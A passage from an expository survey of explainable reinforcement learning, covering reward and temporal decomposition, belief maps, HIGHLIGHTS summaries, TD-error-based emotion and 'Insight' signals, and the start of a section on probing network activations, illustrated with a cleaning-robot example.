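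A single Q-value doesn't show which rewards make it up. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down has one of 3.52. These values are close even though going up earns a single late reward and going down earns a series of small ones.

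There are three main ways to take the sum apart. Applied to the robot at the junction, they give:

| | Left (Q = 1.4) | Right (Q = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| By type of reward | 0.5 from dirt, 0.9 from an exit | 1.0 from an exit |
| By time | 0.5 now, 1 a step later (0.9 after discounting) | 1 now |
| By state and action | 1 visit to "junction, turn left", 0.9 to "passage, drive on" | 1 visit to "junction, turn right" |

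### By type of reward

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) splits the reward into meaningful types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. To explain a preference between two actions, the paper subtracts one action's Q-values from the other's for each reward type. For example, left scores 0.5 higher than right on dirt but 0.1 lower on exits, because the exit on the left is a step further away.

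Some agents have many types of reward. The one OpenAI trained for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a "minimal sufficient explanation", whose main part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the robot, the dirt is enough, because 0.5 is more than 0.1.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from a trained Atari agent, with one type of reward for the gopher it has to fight off and another for the ground. Moving left had Q-values of 0.882 for the gopher and 0.683 for the ground, while moving left and firing had 0.486 and 0.730. The agent preferred not to fire because this raised the gopher Q-value by 0.396 and lowered the ground Q-value by only 0.047.

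Someone has to decide what the types are. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for this, which reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return each component separately.

The components also have to be learned in the right way. In an earlier method called HRA, each component learns as if the agent will go on to maximise that type of reward alone. Its target is

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

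where c is the type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ with the highest total in s′ and use it for every component, so the target is r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺). They prove that, with a table of values and the usual conditions for Q-learning, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

The difference showed up in a small grid world with gold and treasure. An HRA agent directly below the treasure kept moving right into a wall until the run ended. Its gold component predicted rewards as if the agent would fetch the gold, and its treasure component as if the agent would take the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the run and ruled out the gold, so the agent stayed where it was and kept expecting both.

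Juozapaitis and colleagues call explanations from HRA misleading because the components don't match what the policy achieves. The components are misleading as forecasts, but the agent chose its actions by adding them up, so a correct explanation of why it hit the wall includes the gold it predicted but would never collect. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) also uses agents trained with HRA in its user studies. Its charts therefore show participants the values the agent acts on, which may differ from the rewards it will receive.

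Components can also reveal faults in training. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, dominated the decisions of two agents that landed well. Near the landing pad, where the danger of a crash should have mattered most, the explanation consisted of speed and distance to the pad. They also noticed that the HRA agent predicted large positive totals for penalties, which can only be negative. They traced this error, which would not have been visible in the overall Q-value, to the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights.

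### By time

Towers and colleagues call their method Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD). For each action, the network outputs the next N expected rewards and one further number for everything after them:

( E[rₜ₊₁], γE[rₜ₊₂], …, γᴺ⁻¹E[rₜ₊ₙ], remainder )

The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. With N = 2, the robot's network would output (0.5, 0.9, 0) for left and (1.0, 0, 0) for right. Training moves the first entry toward the reward the agent receives, and each later entry toward γ times the entry one place earlier in the next state's list. The 0.9 for left therefore comes from the reward of 1 that the robot expects once it is in the passage.

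When every reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward at a future step is also the probability of receiving one. In one Space Invaders state, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. It was confident about the rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its predictions for later rewards were spread over several steps. In a Seaquest state, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. The agent expected a reward sooner if it fired, but its predictions after that reward were the same for both actions, so waiting one step would have lost it very little reward.

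These agents had already learned to play before Towers and colleagues added TRD. To add it, they trained new networks, with the old agents as teachers, on a million stored steps and four million new ones, so TRD isn't a way of reading an existing network. The new agents scored 399 in Breakout against the teacher's 387, and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man against 2,433. These scores suggest that retraining does little harm to performance, but also that the new agent isn't quite the same as the old one. Its expectations are therefore evidence about the old agent only in the way that a surrogate's decisions are.

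*TalkToAgent* combines a split by time with a split by type. The robot's Q-value for left would then consist of 0.5 from dirt now and 0.9 from an exit one step later.

### By state

An explanation that gives only expected rewards leaves out the states the agent expects to pass through on the way to them. Someone mopping the left passage wants to know whether the robot will come through, even if it would receive no reward there. Saulières counts 16 works that explain actions by expected states and 10 that use expected rewards.

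Yau and colleagues use a belief map, H(s, a), which contains the number of times the agent expects to visit each state-action pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these numbers by the corresponding rewards and adding the results gives the Q-value. For left, this is 1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

### Whether value estimates are enough

Yau and colleagues prove that no general method can compute such a map from the Q-values of an agent that has finished training. In their small decision problem, two paths lead from the starting state s₀ and earn the same return. One agent may intend to take the first path and another the second, but the value estimate at s₀ is the same for both. A procedure that uses only this estimate must therefore give both agents the same explanation, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Yau and colleagues conclude that the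 information has to be collected while the agent learns.

One counterexample is enough to refute a method that is supposed to work for every agent, but it doesn't show that such methods usually fail. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, made this objection but agreed that the example still casts doubt on post-hoc explanations of this kind.

The proof also assumes that the reader has very little information. If we have the robot's whole Q-table and know how the building works, we can look up the best action at the junction, work out where it leads, and repeat until the run ends. For a fully trained robot, this gives us the complete belief map. If Yau and colleagues' two paths begin with different actions, the table will show a tie, so we also need to know how the agent breaks ties.

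We can use this procedure to find where the policy leads, but the agent may have learned to expect something else. Suppose a corridor ends in a turntable that can point towards an east room or a west room, each with an exit worth 1. One robot trained while the turntable always pointed east, and another while it always pointed west. Both also practised starting inside each room, so both learned the value of each room. Their Q-tables are identical, although the first robot's value for driving onto the turntable came entirely from the east exit and the second's from the west exit. Knowing where the turntable points today doesn't help us tell them apart. So a version of the impossibility result still holds even when we have the whole table and the dynamics, but it now concerns where the estimates came from rather than what the robots will do.

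If we don't know the dynamics, we can sometimes recover them from the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals on request. Their procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action reveals which one is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices give an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

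√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the number of sub-goals that the agent can pursue in sequence and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a transition with a probability of 0.9 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 with 10 sub-goals and about 0.045 with 101.

This doesn't help much with intended outcomes. The cleaning robot has one fixed task, so we can't offer it a choice of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that optimises only for the immediate next state. Their guarantee applies to agents that are competent in the actual environment, which excludes the robot whose turntable now points the wrong way.

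Yau and colleagues' proof doesn't cover hidden activations either. Two robots with identical tables contain nothing else to examine, but two deep networks can output identical Q-values and have quite different activations, which might include information about the path ahead. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that agents trained without an explicit model of their environment can learn an implicit one and plan with it. The impossibility that Yau and colleagues prove is therefore limited to value estimates. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can read an intended outcome from a particular network's activations.

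### Recording expectations during training

For an agent with a table of Q-values, collecting the information is simple. Each time action a in state s leads to state s′, Yau and colleagues update the belief map along with the Q-value:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, 1₍s,a₎ is a map with a single visit to (s, a) and zeros everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. This is the Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward.

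The map helps explain why the half-trained robot keeps turning right. After the robot's first trip left, its map for left contains one visit to the dirt and none to the exit, because the map for the passage was still empty when the robot updated the junction. This matches its Q(left) of 0.5. A teacher who looked at the map would see that the exit is missing, whereas a simulation of a left turn would show the robot reaching the exit and make its preference for right seem inexplicable. A second trip left adds 0.9 of a visit to the exit.

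Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-value always agree in this way if both start at zero:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] × R(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. At the start, both sides are zero. If they are equal before an update, we can multiply every term of the map's update by the rewards. The single visit becomes the reward just received, H(s′, a*) becomes Q(s′, a*), and the result is exactly the update for Q. The two sides are therefore still equal afterwards. Nothing in this argument requires the Q-values to be correct, so the map can explain a mistaken estimate as well as an accurate one.

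The proof requires a table, a fixed reward for each pair of state and action, and the right starting values. Designers sometimes start all Q-values high to encourage exploration. If the robot's Q-values started at 2 and its map started empty, part of each Q-value would not come from any expected visit until training had removed the effect of the starting value. If the amount of dirt varied from day to day, the Q-value would depend on the particular rewards the robot had received, which a single fixed reward could not reproduce.

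The guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because one network approximates the Q-values and another the belief map, each with its own errors, and an update for one state also changes the outputs for others. Size is also a problem, since a task with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 Q-values but its belief maps have 9 million entries. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, a deep network produced fuzzier maps than a table did, and the NeurIPS reviewer asked what anyone could conclude from them. Towers and colleagues add that nobody has shown that decomposition by state scales to complex environments.

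### Many maps for one value

With a deep network, we could still multiply the map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value. A large gap would show that something is wrong, but agreement would be only weak evidence that the map is right, because many different maps give the same total.

Suppose the building has a broom cupboard where the robot earns nothing. A map that includes five visits to the cupboard still gives 1.4 for left. Different combinations of visits to rewarded states can also give the same total. For example, 0.8 of a visit to the dirt and 1.0 to the exit give 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. Towers and colleagues found the same problem with rewards over time when a network they trained only on the sum of its expected rewards did not learn the correct individual rewards.

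*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) studies the corresponding question for models of an environment. It calls two models value equivalent if they give the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Adding to the set can rule out more models. If the rewards are known, the set is certain to rule out all but the true transition probabilities once it has as many independent policies as actions and as many independent value functions as states. One policy and its Q-values are far from enough to meet this condition.

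The way the robot's belief map was learned therefore sets it apart. Every visit in a tabular map comes from a transition the robot experienced, so the cupboard's entry stays at zero unless the robot has been there. With a fixed policy, fixed transition probabilities and a discount factor below 1, the update can also settle on only one map. A deep network's map has the same target, but we have to check how close training came to it.

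These maps also call for caution because the robot doesn't use its map to choose actions, so deleting the map wouldn't change what the robot does. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, argue that predicted outcomes can't soundly explain an agent's preference if the agent may not have used them. In their design, one network predicts future totals of features that people have chosen, such as fuel use or a safe landing, and a second network computes the Q-value from these predictions alone. They call an explanation sound if the differences between two actions' predictions, each multiplied by a weight, add up exactly to the difference in Q-value.

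Reward decomposition and TRD also meet this standard, since the agent adds up the parts to choose an action. A belief map in a table doesn't guide the choice, but it seems good enough because it records exactly where the Q-value came from. With deep networks, the map is only a second model trained on the same experience. Another NeurIPS reviewer wanted to see the maps tested on an agent whose intentions the experimenter already knows, or used to change an agent's behaviour. The two turntable robots would make a suitable first test, because we know from their training which exit each should expect.

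### Expectations and forecasts

The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the proof also asked what a belief map adds to running the trained agent and recording where it goes. It adds very little if the agent has trained thoroughly and nothing has changed since, because the map will agree with the recorded paths.

Yau and colleagues use blackjack to compare the hands that an agent has learned to expect with those that a forward simulation produces. The two could differ if, for example, the agent trained with a deck that had no tens or face cards. If it holds 15 and asks for another card, only a seven, eight or nine in that deck would take it over 21, so its belief map gives about a 33 per cent chance of going bust. A simulation with a full deck, in which every rank is equally likely, gives 7 in 13, or about 54 per cent. The simulation correctly predicts that the agent will often lose, but only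 the belief map explains why it took the card.

The reviewer replied that such cases can be engineered but may not matter in realistic settings. The NeurIPS meta-review also treats the mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment as a major assumption that still needed support. The assumption seems safer than this, because every agent that is still learning has some mistaken expectations. The HRA agent that waited for both the gold and the treasure had them because of its training method, without anyone tampering with the environment. It is still unclear how often mistaken expectations persist in large, well-trained agents.

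Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, produce forecasts for an already trained policy by learning from new experience how likely various events are at each future step. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the method doesn't try to recover anything from the old value estimates. It also covers actions the policy would not take, so users can compare them with the chosen one. An earlier method showed only the most likely future, which can leave out a large share of what might happen when outcomes depend partly on chance.

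They tested the forecast on a simulated taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would refuel first and drop them off after more than 20 steps. The two Q-values would not have shown this change of plan. The forecast also showed that a taxi with 10 units might run out of fuel in heavy traffic, so a designer who disliked that risk could increase the penalty for it.

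The task is small enough that Ruggeri and colleagues could compute the exact probabilities, and they found mean squared errors below 0.001 for every event. But for actions that the policy would not choose, the largest individual errors averaged 0.44 for the probability of a drop-off and 0.78 for the probability that the taxi moves. Comparing the chosen action with a rejected one, which is often what people want, can therefore give a badly wrong answer in particular states even though the average error is small.

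The person mopping the left passage needs only a forecast, because what the robot learned to expect doesn't affect them. A developer whose robot keeps taking the wrong turning needs both the forecast and the belief map. If the belief map for left leaves out an exit that the forecast includes, the robot needs more practice on the left. If the map and the forecast agree for both turnings, more training in the same building won't help, and the developer should look at the rewards and the discount factor.

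## Signals built from values and learning errors

Belief maps and forecasts take extra training to produce. It takes less work to show a number that the algorithm already computes in a form people recognise. For example, an agent's Q-values can determine which moments go into a video summary of its behaviour, and its TD error can control a robot's facial expression.

### Choosing which moments to show

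Someone who wants to judge a self-driving car can't watch every journey, and they might spend an hour watching it sit in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore select short clips automatically. Their program scores each state by its importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The cleaning robot's importance score is 0.4 at the junction and 1.4 at the top of the staircase, the same as VIPER's weights for these states. Amir and Amir give the example of a driver in a city, for whom the choice between two turnings is unimportant if both lead to a similar arrival time. The choice of whether to take a motorway exit is important because missing it can cause a long delay.

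The program simulates the agent and computes the importance of every state the agent reaches. A state that scores higher than the least important one in the summary replaces it. Each clip also includes the steps before and after the important state, since a single action means little out of context. In tests on a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

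The most important states may all look alike. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and already contains a staircase (importance 1.4) and the junction (0.4). If the robot then reaches a similar staircase (1.3), the basic program replaces the junction with the new staircase. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state only with the most similar one in the summary, which here is the first staircase. The second staircase scores lower, so the junction stays.

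People picked the stronger of two agents more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with randomly chosen clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for a newer method.

### What the gap depends on

The lowest Q-value may belong to an action the agent would never take. If the junction also had an open lift shaft, its importance would rise from 0.4 to 1.4, although the choice between left and right would be unchanged. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem, which gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. Septon and colleagues instead use the gap between the best and second-best actions, which would still be 0.4. But that gap can understate a state's importance. If two ways past a staircase are equally good, the gap is zero even though a third move would end the run.

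A state can also be important without being difficult. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the importance measure to a small Pac-Man game, and the important states were those right beside the food. Moving away from the food there would be a serious mistake, but few people would need guidance to avoid it.

The agent's Q-values may also be wrong. The half-trained robot's gap at the junction is 0.5, larger than the trained robot's, but the half-trained robot favours the wrong turning. If a robot's estimates are all still zero, every state has an importance of zero, including the top of the staircase. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an agent in a strategy game had learned to expect penalties for attacking its own side's units. The paper calls this "paranoia" and suggests it can be a kind of bug in the value estimates.

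### Confidence is not success

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for other kinds of moments worth showing. These include states that the agent visits unusually often or rarely. They also include high points, where no state that can follow has a higher value, and low points, where none has a lower value. Their program can also show the agent's most likely route from a low point to a high point.

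Another of their measures is how consistently the agent acts in a state. If p(a) is the share of visits on which it takes action a, and N is the number of actions, then

evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

The normalized entropy of an agent's action choices in a state is 0 if it always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all available actions equally often. A robot that can turn only left or right, and turns left on nine visits out of ten, scores about 0.47. Sequeira and Gervasio include visits made during training, so a state can count as uncertain because the agent took a long time to learn what to do there, even if it now acts consistently.

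A low evenness or a large gap between Q-values does not mean that the agent is likely to succeed, because both measures only compare its actions with one another. Suppose there is no dirt, the left exit is open one day in ten and the right exit is always locked. Then Q(left) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and Q(right) is 0. A robot that takes the higher-valued action turns left every time and fails on nine days out of ten. A robot that chooses at random between two equally good exits that are always open has the highest possible evenness and always succeeds.

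Sequeira and Gervasio built an agent that shows the same problem on a larger scale. In the game Frogger, a frog has to cross a road, then cross a river by jumping between floating logs. Their "fear-water" agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the size of the reward for reaching a lilypad on the other side. In 2,000 test games, it never fell into the river, but it never completed a level. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 by running out of moves. At the river bank, it gave jumping into the water a far lower value than any other action. That gap would suggest a very decisive agent, but it reflected the agent's avoidance of the water, which kept it from winning.

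A summary made from one kind of moment can therefore mislead. Sequeira and Gervasio found that viewers who saw only favourable or only unfavourable moments often misjudged the agents. They do not call the clips explanations. A clip can show that the frog stays on the bank, but the viewer still has to work out why.

### Learning errors as emotions

Other researchers translate the TD error into emotions. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of TD errors. Joy corresponds to a positive error and distress to a negative one. Hope and fear correspond to errors the agent anticipates when it imagines a possible future, so they require a model of the environment. Disappointment is the distress that follows an outcome worse than the agent anticipated.

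On its first trip left, the cleaning robot has an error of 0.5 at the dirt, which would count as joy. Once its estimates are correct, the error is zero and the joy is gone, though the reward is the same. If someone then cleans the passage and the robot can't detect the change, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.4 = −0.5, which would count as distress.

Broekens links emotion to the temporal-difference (TD) error instead of the reward or the value mainly because people get used to good fortune. He cites a study that found no measurable difference in lottery winners' joy a year after they won. Similarly, someone who has just won half a million and someone who has just lost half of their million have the same amount of money but feel very different. In Broekens's simulations of an agent walking along a slippery cliff, the agent's simulated fear was greater when the cliff was closer, when it imagined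 more possible futures and when it assumed less control over its actions. These results match findings about people, but they show only that the theory can reproduce such patterns, not that human emotions are TD errors.

The emotion words are labels for calculations. Broekens doesn't claim that a learning machine feels anything, and compares the machine to a weather simulation, which doesn't create rain. The labels may still be useful to someone teaching a robot. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, reviewed 52 papers and found that simulated emotions are mainly used to help an agent learn and to communicate its internal state. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, argue for the second use in robots that learn from people.

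Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, tried such signals with 23 people and the humanoid robot iCub. The robot had to learn a fixed sequence of balls from a row of five, and each person gave it continuous positive or negative feedback with a joystick. In one session, the robot only pointed at the balls. In the other, its face reacted according to the TD error, it looked at a ball before pointing at it, and it moved its hand in mid-air when it was uncertain.

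People started giving the expressive robot relevant feedback during its look, before it began pointing, while with the mechanical robot they started on average halfway through the pointing. They also rated the expressive robot higher for likeability and for its ability to feel joy. Matarese and colleagues conclude that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher. But the face, gaze and hand movements all changed together, so the experiment can't show what the face contributed. They give the main role to the gaze, which showed people which ball the robot was about to choose. That helps a teacher predict the next action, but it isn't information about the robot's learning. The higher ratings for joy don't show that people understood its learning either.

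### What people believe about a learning robot

A signal about learning is most useful if people misjudge learning without it. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer about a learning robot just by watching it. They showed 34 participants three videos of each of two robots, from early, middle and late in training. One robot cleaned a room while avoiding vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. After each video, participants answered open questions about the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. The researchers extracted 1,105 separate statements from the 816 answers.

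Many participants described the robots much as they might describe a person, writing that a robot wanted to map the room, remembered where the vases were or calculated the right path. In an earlier round of interviews with nine people, one inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", though nothing in the reward encoded safety. Others thought a robot had no goal or was not learning.

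Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, went back to the 816 answers and to 204 answers about how participants would teach the robots. They found three patterns of misunderstanding. Some observers mistook exploration for aimlessness and made comments such as "It didn't learn anything". Some overlooked gradual improvement, or thought the robot had gained knowledge and then lost it. Others thought the robot had the wrong priorities, for example that it cared so much about avoiding furniture that it got stuck.

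These beliefs are understandable. An exploring robot does choose some of its actions at random, so observers are wrong only in concluding that it learns nothing from those actions. Our half-trained robot goes right whenever it isn't exploring, so nobody watching could tell that it had learned anything from its first trip left.

However, the participants' average estimates of how much each robot had learned rose steadily and followed the robots' actual learning curves. The case for an extra signal therefore depends on particular observers and moments, such as a teacher who gives up on a robot early in training.

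### The Insight signal

Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal called "Insight" to correct the belief that a failing or exploring robot isn't learning. They set five criteria for such signals:

- Relevance: the signal addresses a misunderstanding that researchers have found in real observers.
- Interpretability: it corresponds to a concept that people grasp intuitively, here the "Aha!" moment.
- Faithfulness: it reflects a mechanism by which the agent evaluates events as it learns.
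- Scalability: it captures the course of learning over short or long periods, whatever the task.
- Generalisability: it uses standard parts of reinforcement learning, so it works with many algorithms.

The signal is the average size of the TD error over the last N steps:

Insightₜ = (|δₜ₋₁| + |δₜ₋₂| + … + |δₜ₋ₙ|) / N

Hilpert and colleagues use N = 5. If the last five errors were 0, 0.4, 0, −0.9 and 0, the signal is (0.4 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.26. With the signs kept, the average would be −0.1. They ignore the signs because they want to show how much the agent has learned, and it can learn as much from a disappointment as from a pleasant surprise. Averaging gives an observer time to notice an error that lasts for only one step.

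Dropping the sign also means the error no longer counts as an emotion in Broekens's theory, where every emotion is either positive or negative. Broekens links the absolute size of the error to arousal, so Insight is closer to a measure of arousal than of joy or distress.

Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8 × 8 grid with two patches of dirt. The robot earned 0.5 for each patch and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. It learned by tabular Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an initial exploration rate of 0.1. The results come from five runs of 300 episodes each.

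At first, the signal rose just after each reward or penalty, and larger rewards produced larger peaks. As the robot repeated a successful route, the peak moved backwards from the exit towards the start, because the value of the exit was spreading to earlier steps. The signal could therefore show learning on steps with no reward. High peaks appeared within the first 2,400 steps, before the robot began to collect rewards more often, and continued in shrinking waves after its performance had levelled off. By the end, the signal had almost disappeared except around the vases.

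The paper defines δ using the value of the next action the agent actually takes, but Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, a difference that matters for reproducing the signal. Suppose the trained robot approaches the junction from a corridor, where its estimate is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, and then turns right to explore. The Q-learning error for the corridor is 0, but the paper's formula gives 0.9 × 1.0 − 1.26 = −0.36, so the signal would rise even though the robot learned nothing from that step.

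### Errors without learning

Even with the right formula, a large error doesn't always mean that the agent is learning something. Suppose a machine pays 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin, and the agent correctly values each play at 0.5. The error on each play is then about +0.5 or −0.5, so the signal stays near 0.5 even though there is nothing left to learn. With a learning rate of 0.1, each play also moves the estimate by about 0.05, but the estimate only fluctuates around the correct value.

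Broekens's theory allows for this, since it holds that errors can persist after learning if outcomes are random. A gambler may be pleased by every win, so "joy" and "distress" could still be reasonable labels for the coin machine. But Hilpert and colleagues express the idea behind Insight as "I have learned something meaningful here", which would be false in this case. Their grid had fixed rewards, so it could not reveal this problem.

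Setting the learning rate to zero gives an even simpler counterexample. The robot's estimates then never change, yet it has an error of 1 every time it reaches the exit. An estimate changes by the learning rate multiplied by the error, so the error alone measures a mismatch rather than an update.

Keeping the sign of the errors would help separate learning from noise. For the coin machine, with the estimate fixed at 0.5, the average signed error over 100 plays would usually be within 0.1 of zero. If the machine always paid 1 and the estimate started at 0, the errors would be 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, all positive. A program would have to keep a separate average for each state and action, since errors of opposite sign could otherwise cancel out. It would also need many visits, which makes the method less suitable for a signal meant to appear within a few steps.

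Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a teacher can use Insight to anticipate changes in behaviour. The early peaks in their test fit this idea, but the size of an error is a poor predictor of whether the agent will act differently. If Q(right) is 1, raising Q(left) from 0 to 0.5 leaves the robot turning right, but raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 makes the robot turn left.

A low signal can also mean either that the robot has mastered the task or that it has settled on a mistake. The half-trained robot, for example, has an error of zero if it stops exploring and always goes right. Hilpert and colleagues sensibly advise the teacher to look at the behaviour as well, and to give more instruction if the signal has dropped but the robot still does the wrong thing. This seems to be the signal's most useful application, at least where rewards are predictable.

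### A true number with a doubtful label

The TD error is about as faithful as an explanation can be, because Q-learning uses it to change its estimates. If we set the error to zero at every step, learning stops. But calling the signal "Aha!" implies something more. In people, "Aha!" refers to suddenly recognizing a solution after being stuck, whereas the signal also peaks when the robot breaks a vase for the first time.

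The word "trauma" is harder to justify. Vases produced by far the highest average signal in the grid, and Hilpert and colleagues compare this to a traumatic memory that never fades. They say the word should not be taken literally, but also that the result suggests the agent "remembers" bad encounters as more traumatic than good ones. But the formula treats gains and losses alike. If the estimates start at zero, the first error at the exit is 1, the same size as the first error at a vase. The error fades at the exit because the robot goes there hundreds of times, but persists at the vases because the robot soon learns to avoid them. Ignoring later rewards, the error at a vase would shrink by a tenth with each collision and fall below 0.1 after 22 collisions. A treasure worth 1 that the robot had found only twice would produce just as high a signal as a vase it had hit twice.

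The signal also can't explain avoidance while it is happening. Hilpert and colleagues imagine a robot that keeps away from an empty corner because it once hit an obstacle there. As long as it stays away, it has no errors there, so a teacher would need a record of past signals to understand why. The low Q-value for entering the corner would explain the avoidance more directly.

Insight concerns how an agent's estimates change and does not explain the decisions of a policy that has stopped learning. A trained robot may turn left with an error of zero whether it is planning or looking up its action in a table. If it still receives rewards, someone could keep computing the error to detect surprises, but this would show only that something unexpected had happened.

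Hilpert and colleagues recognise that people may see an expressive robot as more sentient or capable than it is. As a safeguard, they derive the signal from real learning updates. This guarantees that the number behind the signal is real, but not that its label is accurate, and a teacher who sees a light marked "Aha!" will respond to the label.

The Insight study included no new data from people, so it is unknown whether teachers would understand the signal, teach better with it or read too much into it. The study also doesn't establish how a robot should display the signal or how many steps to average over. *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023) examined how TD-based expressions affect the teacher and the robot's learning, and a trial of Insight could do the same. It should compare the "Aha!" label with a neutral one, such as "prediction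 error", and include a robot with random rewards. A teacher who believed the "Aha!" label might keep waiting for that robot to finish learning even though it had nothing left to learn.

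## Plans and concepts found inside the network

One way to find out whether a trained cleaning robot plans its route or looks up its action in a table is to examine the activations inside its network. Claims about what those activations contain come in three strengths:

- Decoding: an observer can work out a concept, such as whether there is dirt in the left passage, from the activations.
- Use: the robot's behaviour depends on those activations in the way the concept predicts.
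- Mechanism: we know how the network computes the concept and turns it into an action.

Suppose one unit responds to dirt, but no later unit takes any input from it. An observer could detect dirt perfectly by reading that unit, yet the robot would act the same without the unit, so a claim that the robot uses it would be false.

### Reading a concept with a probe

To train a probe for dirt, we run the robot, record the activations of one layer at many moments, and label each recording according to whether there was dirt in the left passage. We then fit a small classifier to some of the recordings and test it on the rest. A linear probe gives each class k a score

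lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ a list of learned weights, and it picks the class with the highest score. If the layer has two units and the weights are (2, −1) for "dirt" and (0, 1) for "clean", activations of (0.9, 0.3) give scores of 1.5 and 0.3, so the probe's answer is "dirt".

A probe can accurately predict a concept that the network hasn't computed, because the information may already be easy to read from the input. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) made this comparison for two world models, networks that learn to predict the next screen of an Atari game. It measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. In Breakout, a linear probe on a model called IRIS predicted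 the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85, against −1.31 from raw pixels. For the paddle, the scores were 0.9994 from IRIS and 0.9989 from raw pixels. The ball result is evidence that IRIS extracts something from the screen, but the paddle result isn't, because the probe does almost as well on the pixels alone.

A probe may also memorise its answers. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. For the robot, we could assign each junction in the building a fixed random letter, A or B. The letters played no part in the robot's training, so a probe that predicts them has learned them itself. If a probe is right about dirt 95 per cent of the time and about the letters 90 per cent of the time, its accuracy on dirt is little evidence that the network represents dirt. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Zhang's controls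 included shuffled labels, which are an easier test to pass. If the same junction gets a different letter in each recording, memorising junctions doesn't help on new recordings, so even a probe that memorises will predict the letters poorly and pass the test.

Small probes reduce both risks. A very flexible probe, like the flexible alignment maps discussed earlier, may itself perform the computation that we then credit to the network.

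### Changing the activations

No comparison between probes can establish use, which takes an intervention. A simple one is to add a class's weights to the activations and let the agent carry on:

g′ = g + wₖ

Suppose the left passage is clean and the activations are (0.2, 0.6), which the probe classifies as "clean". Adding (2, −1) gives (2.2, −0.4), which it classifies as "dirt". If the robot now turns left even though the passage is still clean, this direction in its activations affects its choice.

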